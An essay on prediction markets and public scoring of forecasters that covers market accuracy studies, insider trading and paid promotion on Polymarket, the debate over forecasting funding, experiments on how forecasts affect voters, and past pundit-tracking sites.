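Prediction markets owe much of their fame to the 2024 US presidential election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that prices on Kalshi, Polymarket and the Betfair exchange were more accurate on the national race than every forecast based on polls. Critics had objected that the traders were unrepresentative, and many did bet on the side they seemed to prefer. Using the 2024 vote in traders' home areas as a rough guide to their politics, the study found a partisan gap of about seven percentage points in the direction of casual traders' bets, but no gap among people with more than 100 trades, who set the prices.

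One election is weak evidence, though, because a pundit who recklessly gave Trump a 99% chance would have scored better than Polymarket. Buterin notes that Polymarket gave Trump about 60% when others gave 50%, and doesn't find that very impressive.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the truth. One of the researchers writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that, a day before companies announced their earnings, markets were right 78% of the time and Wall Street analysts 62%. The traders had an advantage because they could see the analysts' forecasts before betting.

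*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. They tended to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while the losers tended to accept the price on offer. One of the researchers has since said that the team also found Polymarket's prices accurate and unbiased on average, and that more trading didn't improve accuracy beyond a certain point. So readers who trust a price are mostly trusting a few skilled people whose names they don't know.

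The averages hide some errors that readers could correct if they knew about them:

- **Long shots.** Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices become more accurate as the deadline approaches. But they also found a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply.
- **Politics.** In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, political prices were too close to 50%. A political event priced at 70% therefore tends to happen more than 70% of the time.
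- **Personal goals.** In *Crowds Believe in You*, traders overestimated how often people would do what they had set out to do.

The political scientist Joshua Clinton told DL News that similar markets on the 2024 election had different prices, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders had been reacting to political news, the prices should have moved together.

It's also unclear how much the money matters. Manifold uses play money, yet *Crowds Believe in You* cites evidence that its prices are about as accurate as those on traditional markets. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares forecasts of central bank decisions and reports an average error score of 0.102 for superforecasters, who don't have to bet, and 0.126 for Polymarket. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' predictions, and central banks are a narrow subject, but the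 result suggests that careful people can match a market without staking money if someone scores their forecasts.

### What people bet on

A market is useful to the public only if people bet on things the public needs to know. Sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, while sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80% of Polymarket's (Asterisk, 2026). The number of new political markets on Polymarket more than doubled in 2025, but the number of new sports markets grew about ten times as fast, according to *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption research group ACDC.

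Buterin has himself become critical of prediction markets' reliance on uninformed bettors. In a February post covered in The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026), he worried about short-term bets with no "societal information value". He sees nothing immoral in taking money from people with silly opinions, but thinks there is "something fundamentally 'cursed'" about depending on it, because platforms then have a reason to encourage uninformed betting.

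Hanson admits that bettors who want fun, or protection against a risk, pay for today's markets and so choose their subjects, but this worries him less. He compares them to people who buy hot dogs, whose purchases make bread cheaper for those who prefer ham sandwiches. Eventually he wants the people who need an answer to pay for it. In his 1990 paper, he imagines a foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and puts millions into betting markets on it. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, keeps the result secret while it places its bets, then publishes and makes $400,000. The foundation gets its answer without deciding which scientists to fund.

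Nobody has yet done much of this for public questions. Buterin hoped in 2024 that AI would make it affordable, since no expert would spend hours on a market that offers a few hundred dollars in profit, but an AI system might. AI forecasters are now good enough to try. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. But such systems will trade where they can make the most money, which at the moment is mostly in sport.

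### How Polymarket finds its bettors

Money gives traders a reason to be honest about probabilities, but platforms earn more when more people trade, so they lack the same reason to be honest about trading. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report on more than 1,100 videos in which paid influencers appeared to win bets on Polymarket. In 70% of the videos, nobody had placed a real bet, although the influencers appeared to win $1.9 million. Some videos used faked or outdated news coverage to claim wins of about $1 million on bets that would have lost $166,000.

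According to the Journal, Polymarket built a copy of its own site for the videos, and creators said it asked them to reshoot videos that looked too obviously fake. Masnick's account includes no reply from the company. One creator compared the videos to fast-food commercials, in which the burger looks better than the one customers get.

In October, *Inside Polymarket's Paid Quote-Retweet Esports Program* (Klimentov, 2026) described a more open scheme. Polymarket was paying over 800 people, including commentators, players and team managers, to repost its esports content with a comment, for between $10 and several hundred dollars a post. X marks these posts as paid partnerships, and Polymarket has detailed disclosure rules, but one of its representatives told participants that the posts needed "to look organic". Polymarket did not answer Klimentov's questions.

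Neither campaign changes a price directly. By Hanson's reasoning they may improve prices, since they bring in more uninformed traders for better-informed ones to profit from. But the accuracy that readers get for free then depends on a supply of people who expect to win and mostly don't. Three researchers who worked on the 588-million-trade study told Investments & Wealth Review that about 40% of users are in profit, while the top 0.1% of traders take roughly half of all gains. The reposts also create a problem for X's users, who see a market price beside an opinion that looks independent but that the market's owner has paid for.

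### Bettors who change the outcome

When people bet on an event, some of them will try to influence it or how others report it. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, received death threats after his accurate report on a missile attack went against one side of a Polymarket bet. A commenter under *Forecasting is Way Overrated* cited this case, along with an investigation into whether someone had tampered with an airport thermometer that Polymarket used to settle a bet. Writers on ethics at Santa Clara University also describe bettors pressing journalists to confirm or deny events. Polymarket settles disputes through a vote by holders of a crypto token, but the voters still need evidence, so bettors can stand to gain a lot of money by pressuring a single reporter or tampering with a single instrument.

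Buterin responds to such worries by arguing that the stock market already has this problem, since a politician who could cause a disaster could profit by betting that shares will fall. That is a good reply for wars and financial crises, but share prices don't depend on whether a thermometer reads one degree too high. Prediction markets reward people for changing small things that nobody previously had a reason to change. Hanson accepts the problem but replies that it affects every institution that pays for information, since people also stage events to get into the newspapers. He thinks it is more visible in prediction markets because they are better at turning money into effort.

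Insider trading is a harder problem for advocates of market prices, because it makes prices more accurate. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a soldier who had helped plan the capture of Maduro, alleging that he used classified information to bet $33,000 on the raid and made about $400,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). Two months earlier, Israel had indicted two people for betting with military secrets (Dubach, 2026, *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*). ACDC found that long-shot bets in Polymarket's military markets won 52% of the time, when they should usually lose. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of Polymarket's biggest winners. Both could be right, since an insider may need only one bet and so might not be among the biggest winners.

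The companies have responded with penalties and new rules. Kalshi fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who had bet on their own races. Both platforms now bar politicians from trading on their own campaigns, athletes from trading on their own leagues, and employees from trading on contracts tied to their employers. But early information is also part of what the industry sells. Vlad Tenev, whose company Robinhood is a partner of Kalshi, has praised prediction markets for giving people the news "in some cases before it even happens" (murmurationstwo, *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*).

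Hanson thinks the rules are a mistake. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg, because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. He would let organisations use contracts to protect their secrets, but says that any law forbidding officials to bet should also forbid them to talk to reporters. Bourne raised a weakness in this comparison with him. If someone bets on a secret raid, the target can watch the price move, whereas a newspaper that learns of the raid can check the story, ask the government about the risks and wait to publish until the soldiers are home.

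### Being right in public

Supporters of personal records have a more basic objection, Raemon's complaint that markets reward people for finding badly priced contracts and not for making useful predictions. This is partly fair, because in the formula for expected profit a trader's gain depends on the size of the pricing error and the depth of the market, not on the importance of the subject.

Market depth helps a little in directing rewards to important questions. Under Althaus and Kokotajlo's scheme, the user who corrected an obscure planning forecast could expect 81 times the reward of the analyst who improved a presidential election forecast. In a real market, the election would pay better if its market were more than 81 times as deep, which it probably would be. But markets are deep where people enjoy betting, so a football final would also pay far better than most questions of public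 policy.

Traders also have little reason to explain themselves until they have finished buying. Hanson's imaginary laboratory publishes its results because it makes money only once others are convinced, but most traders can wait for the event. Many use pseudonyms, as did "ricosuave666", one of the accounts in the Israeli case. A reader who sees the price doesn't learn the reasons for it, or whom to ask about a related question that has no market. A person's track record would be most useful for such questions.

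Market prices and personal records can also work together. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests judging pundits by how much an investor would have made by betting on each of their claims. If a pundit was certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the market said 50%, the investor would have paid $5 for a $10 contract and lost the $5. Betting on a pundit who kept predicting that the sun would rise would earn almost nothing, since those contracts would already cost nearly $10. This method makes it much easier to compare people who forecast different events, but it works only where a market exists.

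Alexander himself worries that people who are often wrong, but occasionally right when nobody else is, would lose money on this measure despite contributing important ideas. Some of them would make money. If an investor spends 50 cents on each of ten claims by a pundit that the market prices at 5%, and one comes true, the investor pays $5 and gets $10 back. But if only one in fifty such claims came true, the investor would lose $15, even if that claim was the most important thing anybody wrote that year.

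## The case that public scoring changes little

Personal records and market prices can help a society only if they change what somebody believes or does. In April 2026 a forecaster called Marcus argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that they hardly ever have. His argument is somewhat more credible because he would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful. He ranked first on Manifold for about a year, still ranked eighth more than two years after he quit, and made a five-figure sum on Polymarket.

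Marcus is writing for effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. He estimates that the movement's donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting websites, tournaments, research and software, and he expects to see results from that much spending. He cites results elsewhere in the movement, including hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages and about 200,000 lives that the Against Malaria Foundation has saved. For forecasting, he finds nothing of the form "this forecasting happened, and now we have made demonstrably better decisions".

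Marcus's total is rough. He wrote "~$125M" in one comment and about $100 million in another, and the Swift Centre, which he had listed among the recipients of millions, replied that it had received no such sum. A user called Ben answered on 28 April with *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, which estimates that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that recently closed its forecasting fund, spent about $50 million on forecasting over close to a decade, or roughly $5 million a year. The two estimates partly cover different things, since Marcus also counts other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. Marcus's argument works about as well with $50 million, if the money really achieved nothing.

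Marcus thinks the money kept coming because forecasting is a game that feels like work. Someone can spend an evening moving a market on an AI question from 57% to 53% and believe they have improved the world's knowledge. When a reader asked whether a year on Manifold had at least taught him something, he said he was no better at the end than at the start.

Marcus also compares forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose fans go looking for problems it might solve. This criticism applies only partly to public tracking, because its supporters started from the problem that pundits keep their audiences after being badly wrong. His second point is harder to answer. He argues that useful products spread quickly, and that by now almost everyone important has heard of Polymarket and Kalshi, yet people mainly use them to bet on sport. One commenter objected that seatbelts and childproof medicine caps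 were useful too, and caught on only after long campaigns. That's true, but a seatbelt protects even passengers who have no interest in road safety, while a track record helps only readers who look at it.

Organisations with far more at stake than a casual reader often don't check forecasters' accuracy either. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), Hanson discusses a complaint by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and little or nothing on finding out which were accurate. Some firms, including Google, have run forecasting platforms for their staff. According to a commenter under Marcus's post, these tended to work well and then fall out of use. Hanson blames their abandonment on cognitive biases and on the way the platforms upset hierarchies.

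### Decisions that forecasts may have changed

Several people took up Marcus's challenge to name a decision. The longest answer came from Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the largest recipients of the money. He later reposted it as *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what to do as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. The case he could describe is modest. Participants in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better ones.

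Marcus offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the rest. Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. Even if everything Rosenberg lists is true, it is better evidence for commissioned research for particular clients than for public scoring. An official who pays for an expert panel on one question has already decided to listen, whereas a score beside a pundit's name has to influence people who never asked for it.

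Eva Vivalt, a researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Marcus's post that the vast majority of places interested in forecasts will not do anything substantive with them. She too supported forecasting, and could think of interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year. She knew of no randomised trials that could settle the matter and was working on one.

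Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and uses market odds every week, gave the most concrete reply. Pressed to name one thing he had done differently, he said he had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. He had also built a website that would text subscribers if the market odds of a nuclear launch rose above 90%. Marcus called the example interesting but didn't change his mind.

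It is a real decision, though whether it was a better one depends on the price, and another commenter noticed a reason why the price would be too low. Someone who bets on a nuclear explosion collects only if money still has value afterwards. If p is the true chance of an explosion and d is the chance that an explosion makes money worthless, the fair price is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The commenter guessed that d is at least 25%. At 25%, a true risk of 4% would trade at about 3%, so anyone using such a market to decide when to evacuate should set their threshold about a quarter lower than they otherwise would.

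One commenter had credited prediction markets with a much bigger effect, helping to push Joe Biden out of the 2024 presidential race. A user who had read a book about the episode reported that the people who mattered seemed unaware of the markets, though very interested in polls. The commenter's confidence that markets had changed history fell from about 70% to 42%.

Ben's post relies on the claim that hundreds of thousands of people have made slightly better decisions because of sites like Manifold. He compares these sites with Wikipedia, whose value nobody can measure precisely either. But a person who looks up a drug interaction on Wikipedia knows what to do with the answer, and Ben gives no count or survey showing what visitors to Manifold do with theirs. He agrees with Marcus that tens of millions of dollars more would probably bring a poor return.

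Others cited *AI 2027* as a forecast that clearly changed what people talk about, and one thought the US vice-president had read it. Eli Lifland, who helped write it, says he is more excited about such work than about ordinary forecasting questions because its value lies mostly in new ways of thinking rather than in the numbers. This gives the sceptics some support, since it suggests that a detailed story influenced people when scores had not. But Lifland also says that some readers now take the scenario more seriously because events have followed it more closely than they expected. These readers checked a forecast against events and changed whom they listened to without a tracker. It is unclear how many people do this, because Lifland heard only from those who wrote to him or posted about it.

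### Whether markets cured the overconfidence of 2016

The dispute over whether markets ended the overconfidence of 2016 is about what the public is told. The table lists all the figures from the commenter who thought the markets had been about as wrong as the media, with a Brier score for each. Because Hillary Clinton lost, the score is the square of the probability given to her.

| Source | Chance of a Clinton win | Date of the figure | Brier score |
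|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight (Nate Silver) | 68% | Night before the vote | 0.46 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 83% | October | 0.69 |
| The New York Times | 84% | Night before the vote | 0.71 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 90% | Not stated | 0.81 |
| PredictWise, based on markets | 91% | October | 0.83 |
| Huffington Post | 98% | Night before the vote | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | Not stated | 0.98 |

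The commenter who collected the numbers conceded that "the forecast dates here are not identical". The market figures are from October and three of the others are from the eve of the vote, after the markets had had weeks to move, so the table can't settle whether markets did better or worse than the media. Still, several respectable outlets were recklessly confident, and the markets of the time would not obviously have corrected them. The commenter challenged the other side to "define the comparison", and nobody did. A good comparison would count how often outlets that quote market prices, and outlets that don't, give 95% or more to something that then fails to happen.

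Forecasters working from much the same polls could differ this much because they disagreed about how wrong polls tend to be. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, give the usual conversion. If a candidate's expected share of the vote is s, and the typical error is σ percentage points, then

chance of winning = Φ((s − 50) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the size of a lead into a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote has an 87% chance if σ is 4.4 points. If the forecaster thinks the error is half as large, the same lead gives 99%. Westwood and colleagues cite research which found that the total error in polls is about twice the sampling error that many pollsters report, so this is an easy mistake to make. A record of many settled forecasts would expose a forecaster who kept making it, but presidential elections come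 only every four years.

### What making forecasts does to people

Supporters hope that scoring will change the people it scores as well as their audiences. Tetlock and colleagues set out the argument in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). A pundit who says that a policy "might" cause a disaster could mean any probability from 10% to 90%, and if no disaster follows, can say that it nearly happened or is still on its way. In a tournament, people must commit to a number and a date.

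Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting makes people less extreme. As Harford (2018) describes in *Why good forecasters become better people*, they randomly assigned volunteers either to forecast in a tournament or to a control group. One question was whether Donald Trump would announce US withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

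Random assignment makes this the best evidence that forecasting changes people. Since everyone had volunteered, differences in interest in forecasting can't explain the result. But Good Judgment says in its summary that the tournament lasted two years and that the moderate views belonged to participants who "actively engaged" in it. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers left out people who stopped forecasting, because those who remained may have been more patient and open-minded to begin with.

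The researchers' abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), explains why they expected the effect. It groups tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler: exploring opposing perspectives, finding out how little one understands about cause and effect, and answering to an audience whose views are hard to guess. A tournament has something of all three. But a user on X usually knows what their followers think, and moving a slider under a post takes a few seconds, while a tournament lasts months. These are further reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to casual forecasters on X. The experiment also didn't test people who only look at scores.

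It also measured moderation rather than accuracy. If one party is right about a question, a person who moves from that party's answer to the middle becomes more moderate and less accurate. Of the three things collective sanity could mean, this experiment bears on what people believe, and only indirectly.

Later work has not really repeated the test. The John Templeton Foundation funded a project to find out which parts of a tournament, such as feedback on accuracy or contact with opponents' reasons, make people more open-minded. An early pilot, *Does participation in forecasting tournaments promote intellectual humility?* (Lau, 2022), compared 24 superforecasters with 19 subject experts. The superforecasters revised their forecasts more often, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.105), and none of the other differences was significant. The pilot also couldn't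 isolate the effect of taking part, because both groups were forecasting. *Predicting progress*, based on a three-year tournament with 520 people, tests whether humble people forecast better, not whether forecasting makes people humbler.

An experiment on partisan facts partly supports public tracking. In *Do you really believe that?*, researchers asked Americans for their attitudes on divisive subjects, then paid them for accurate estimates of the relevant data. About 15% of Republicans had strongly rejected the claim that temperatures rose over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats had strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. The paid estimates showed no such extreme groups. Part of the change may come from the switch from a scale of agreement to a numerical estimate. But many people who say extreme things about facts seem to know better when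 something depends on it. A tracker would then be worth having even if it changed no private beliefs, because public statements would become more honest.

### What reading a forecast does to people

Far more people would see forecasts than make them. Westwood and colleagues ran two experiments on how Americans respond to election forecasts, and the results give mixed support for showing probabilities to the public.

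In one experiment, 4,151 people read about an imaginary Senate race in which they agreed with one of the candidates. Some saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, from 45% to 55%. Others saw the matching chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw only the chance of winning were on average 0.07 more certain of who would win than people who saw only the vote share.

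Among people who saw the best numbers, 55% of the vote or an 87% chance of winning, the probability misled its readers about the vote share but gave them a better idea of the candidate's chance of winning. Those who saw the 87% chance expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, a landslide, while those who saw the vote share expected 56.5%, which is nearly right. When asked how likely the candidate was to win, the first group answered 69.9% on average and the second 59.6%. Both answers were too low, but the first group's was 10 points closer to the truth.

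Some of the damage came from people mistaking the chance of winning for the vote share. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost that number as their estimate of the vote share, compared with 2.1% of people who saw both numbers. This confusion may be less of a problem for most of the forecasts a tracker would show, since "a 70% chance that the bill passes" has no vote share to confuse it with.

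The second experiment was a game that imitated voting. Each of 1,171 people started with $15 and played five rounds, each time as a member of one of two teams. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning. They believed that both figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had chosen them at random.

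A win was worth $4 more than a loss, so voting made financial sense only if the player had more than a one in four chance of deciding the result. Players didn't calculate this way, and many voted when the race was far from even. But fewer voted as the chance of winning moved further from 50%. Turnout was about 3.4 percentage points lower for a team with a 70% chance than in an even race, and about 6.9 points lower for a team with a 90% chance. The vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

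Westwood and colleagues point out that Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one point each. Forecasts could have lost her those states only by keeping more Democrats than Republicans at home, which the researchers think is possible because the websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, though, they say that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts were decisive in 2016. Real voters also have reasons to vote that the game left out, such as a sense of duty. In the first experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever numbers they had seen.

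They also ran two smaller replications of the first experiment, with 275 and 178 people. One found no detectable difference between races for the House, the Senate and the presidency. The other found that people were less certain when the candidate they disliked was ahead. Neither repeated the voting game. The closest evidence from real votes is older research they cite on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does.

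The game is the only one of these experiments that measured a decision, and it isn't obvious that the people who stayed out decided badly. If a race is lopsided, a person who skips it loses very little. The harm comes when the forecast is overconfident. If the game's results carried over linearly to real elections, a forecast of 99% would cut turnout by about 8 points and one of 68% by about 3. Forecasters published both probabilities in 2016. Sceptics can cite the experiment as evidence that publishing probabilities does harm, but it is also a reason to find out which forecasters say 99% too often.

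### Market odds and trust in results

Newer worries concern market prices, which now appear beside the news. Fortune (2026) reported in September that election administrators feared losing public confidence if Americans came to think that bettors influence the outcome. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) describes a survey for a group of large election offices, in which over a third of likely voters said that a result at odds with the betting markets would lower their trust in the election.

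If people do react that way, even accurate odds will make some of them suspicious. Among 100 races in which the favourite is correctly priced at 90%, about ten favourites will lose, and a third of voters would find each of those results a little suspicious. Readers who understood calibration would be suspicious if none of the favourites lost. However, the survey asked people to imagine their reaction, and most of the evidence on market odds so far comes from surveys like this one. Researchers could instead show odds to some voters and not others before a real election, then ask both groups whether they trusted the count.

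Survey results also differ on how many people see the odds. In a February 2026 poll of 1,008 likely voters for Paradigm (2026), an investment firm that used the results to argue for better regulation of the industry, 36% said they already used prediction markets. According to Bashir (2026), 19% looked at odds without betting. Two months later, Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 4.20.26* (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about prediction markets, and 54% said nothing. Both polls could be right only if most people who had heard anything were also users, which seems unlikely. Paradigm's respondents came from an online exchange where people sign up to answer surveys, and they may well be keener on trading apps than the average voter. Whichever poll is closer, many Americans have yet to see a market price, so any effect on public beliefs must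 so far be limited.

### Deferring to the people with the best scores

Some critics think that if public scoring did catch on, it would make collective judgement worse, because readers would copy the top-ranked forecasters and stop thinking for themselves.

The worry has a mathematical basis. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* notes that combining independent forecasts substantially improved accuracy in a large political tournament. When forecasts are independent, their errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 people estimate how many seats a party will win, each is typically wrong by 20 seats, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only 2. If a leaderboard then reveals a star forecaster who is typically wrong by 10, and everyone moves halfway towards the star's estimate, each person will typically be wrong by about 11 seats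 instead of 20. But the average will typically be wrong by about 5 instead of 2, because everyone now shares half of the star's error.

So deference can make each person better informed while making the crowd's average less accurate. In practice, people's errors are related even before they defer to anyone, so deference harms the average less. Which effect matters more depends on whether people act individually, as when they decide whether to stock up on food, or through a combined judgement such as a market price or a vote.

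Westwood and colleagues report that at about 8.15 p.m. on the night of the 2018 midterm elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, because it was drawing biased conclusions from partial counts. The odds of a Republican win on the prediction market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method, and the Republicans lost the House. Traders with money at stake had apparently repeated a reputable forecaster's error, which some of them could have caught by looking at the counts.

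Forecasts about AI are a longer-lasting example. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a commenter under Marcus's post asked why superforecasters whom Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had paid for their views were so much further off about this than the commenter and one other person. Another user suggested that the superforecasters had relied on how often similar things had happened before, and that most people are bad at choosing what counts as similar when the subject is advanced AI. The first commenter concluded that all the deference to superforecasters had been misplaced modesty. Rosenberg, whose institute works with many superforecasters, admits that he has been underwhelmed by how accurate they and typical experts have been on AI progress. The institute is now trying to identify people who are good at forecasting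 AI in particular.

A good record on one subject can be a poor guide to another, as Piers Corbyn's weather bets showed, so a single overall score would mislead readers. Separate scores for each subject would help, but each would rest on fewer settled forecasts. Two well-known researchers placed second and third in one of the annual surveys in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress. Some people cite this as a reason to listen to the two researchers, but one of the surveys' organisers thinks that reads too much into so few questions. In the same survey, people who expected advanced AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the scores didn't help readers judge when it would arrive, which was the question they cared about most.

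In an experiment reported in Chen's *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (2023), people changed their forecasts more often when their teammates agreed with one another, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The experiment took place in the first year of the Templeton project's tournament for ordinary people. The 518 participants forecast things like carbon dioxide levels and the American poverty rate, then saw forecasts and reasons attributed to five teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' answers. Half of the participants saw teammates who gave largely the same reasons, and half saw teammates who gave different ones. The first group also felt warmer towards conservatives than the second, but the groups did not differ significantly in their feelings towards liberals or moderates, and one result out of three may be due to chance. Everyone in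 the experiment made forecasts, so it bears on how to run a tournament but not on whether forecasting reduces polarisation.

Defenders of visible records can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that people already defer to others, mostly those they find confident or likeable. A reader who switches from a loud pundit to an accurate one is no less independent than before. One commenter thinks good forecasters' main skill is resisting obviously wrong beliefs, and that others benefit from seeing their opinions, but suggests using them cautiously. A market at 40% doesn't prove that the chance is 40%, but it lets a reader dismiss anyone who claims it is below 10% or above 80%.

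Another commenter checks posts against market prices, as Buterin does, but also asks how much the writer has bet. Someone who is certain that China will invade Taiwan in 2026 stands to make a lot of money by betting on it. Asking about bets takes more thought than accepting the post or the price, and it requires the reader to be a bit suspicious already.

Designers can also protect independence by asking for a user's own forecast before showing anyone else's, as Chen's tournament did. The first answers can then be averaged as independent judgements, and the revised ones let people learn from each other. Rosenberg wants forecasts published with detailed reports by experts who disagree, so that decision-makers can examine the reasoning behind a number. Such reports often don't exist, and they take much longer to write than a probability, which may be why trackers rarely include them.

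## Earlier attempts to keep score of public forecasts

Most websites that tracked pundits' records struggled to last, as we would expect if the sceptics are right that few people will look those records up. The longest-running one covers only the stock market, and hardly any pundits have ever joined such a site by choice.

### Records kept by hand

The Long Now Foundation set up Long Bets, one of the oldest schemes, in the early 2000s. Two people who disagree about the future each stake money, and the winner's chosen charity gets it when the bet ends, which can take decades. Warren Buffett bet there that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008, and won. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post about Wrong Tomorrow called Long Bets "rather sparse". The shortage of bets is probably unavoidable, because each one needs two willing people and a long wait. Long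 Bets does attract famous people, perhaps because each can choose the one question they answer. But nobody builds up a record that way, and readers can learn very little about Buffett's judgement from one bet.

The longest record of individual pundits' forecasts is probably CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026). From 2005 to 2012 CXO, an investment research firm, collected and graded 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market by 68 commentators. Only 46.9% were right.

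Stock market forecasts are about the easiest kind to check, since anyone can look up the S&P 500 index. CXO counted a bullish forecast as right only if shares rose by more than they normally do, about 0.6% in a month, 4% in six months and 8% in a year. Someone who told investors to buy for the next six months was graded wrong if the index rose by 1%. CXO left out forecasts that were too vague to grade. As a rule of thumb, it wanted at least 20 reasonably independent forecasts over two years from each commentator. It admits that many weren't independent, because a person who writes every week about the next six months is largely repeating one forecast.

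CXO Advisory links to responses from ten of the commentators, including Jim Cramer, the host of CNBC's *Mad Money*, and Jack Schannep, who had ranked third with 65.6%. Another commentator, who published in Japan, disputed one grade among thousands, complaining that CXO had started the five-day measurement for a February 2009 forecast a day late and so recorded a fall of 9.9% instead of 5.7%. CXO Advisory checked the timestamp and replied that the article had come out early on the same date in New York.

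Journalists used the record too. Talking Biz News reported that Harry Domash, a business columnist at the Santa Cruz Sentinel, recommended it to his readers when it covered only 31 commentators. After a bad 2012 for market pundits, The Wall Street Journal quoted CXO's figure of 47% for their median accuracy, in a passage that Pragmatic Capitalism reprinted. The record ran for eight years, and the people in it cared enough to argue about it.

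CXO stopped after 2012 but later resumed with forecasts made from 2022 onwards. By 2 December 2026 it was following 42 commentators and had graded 21 of them. They were right on 42% of 1,222 forecasts, while someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time.

Eight commentators have grades from both periods, which allows a rough test of whether an old record helps people choose whom to follow. The three who were right more than half the time in the first period, Louis Navellier, Bob Doll and Gary Kaltbaum, fell to 46%, 41% and 42% in the second. They still did better than four of the other five. The old grades would therefore have been a little useful, but they may mostly have identified people who are always bearish. In the rising market since 2022, a commentator who was always bearish would have been right only 23% of the time. Jeremy Grantham,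 who made no bullish forecasts, was right 19% of the time.

Nobody had a comparable record for pundits in general. Cegłowski looked for one in early 2009 and described the closest attempts he found on his blog, Idle Words. One was Punditwatch, which followed a short list of popular pundits. It belonged to Hubdub, a website where people voted on predictions for points, and ended quietly in September 2008 after less than a year.

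Cegłowski's interest began with an article in which the economist Robert Barro gave a 20% chance of a depression. Cegłowski called this "a shining diamond of unfalsifiability", because Barro would be right whatever happened. One such forecast can't be proved wrong, but readers could check a long series for calibration. Cegłowski finally looked for a prediction tracker because of a CNBC panel that kept asking the writer Nassim Taleb for stock picks while Taleb tried to explain how little anyone can foresee. In response, Cegłowski built Wrong Tomorrow, a site that simply listed predictions and outcomes, so it would not have caught a pundit whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low. He hoped the site might hold pundits to account and discourage the media from reporting expert predictions as news.

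Yudkowsky welcomed the site because he thought a plain registry could grow much faster than a betting market, and because nobody else was tracking pundits' records. He wanted the community to do most of the work, as on Wikipedia. Hanson commented that the site would make an important contribution if it evaluated as many predictions as it promised. Readers pointed out that users could submit predictions that had already failed, which made it easy to pick out a pundit's worst ones. One reader also doubted that anybody could track every testable prediction without a large paid staff.

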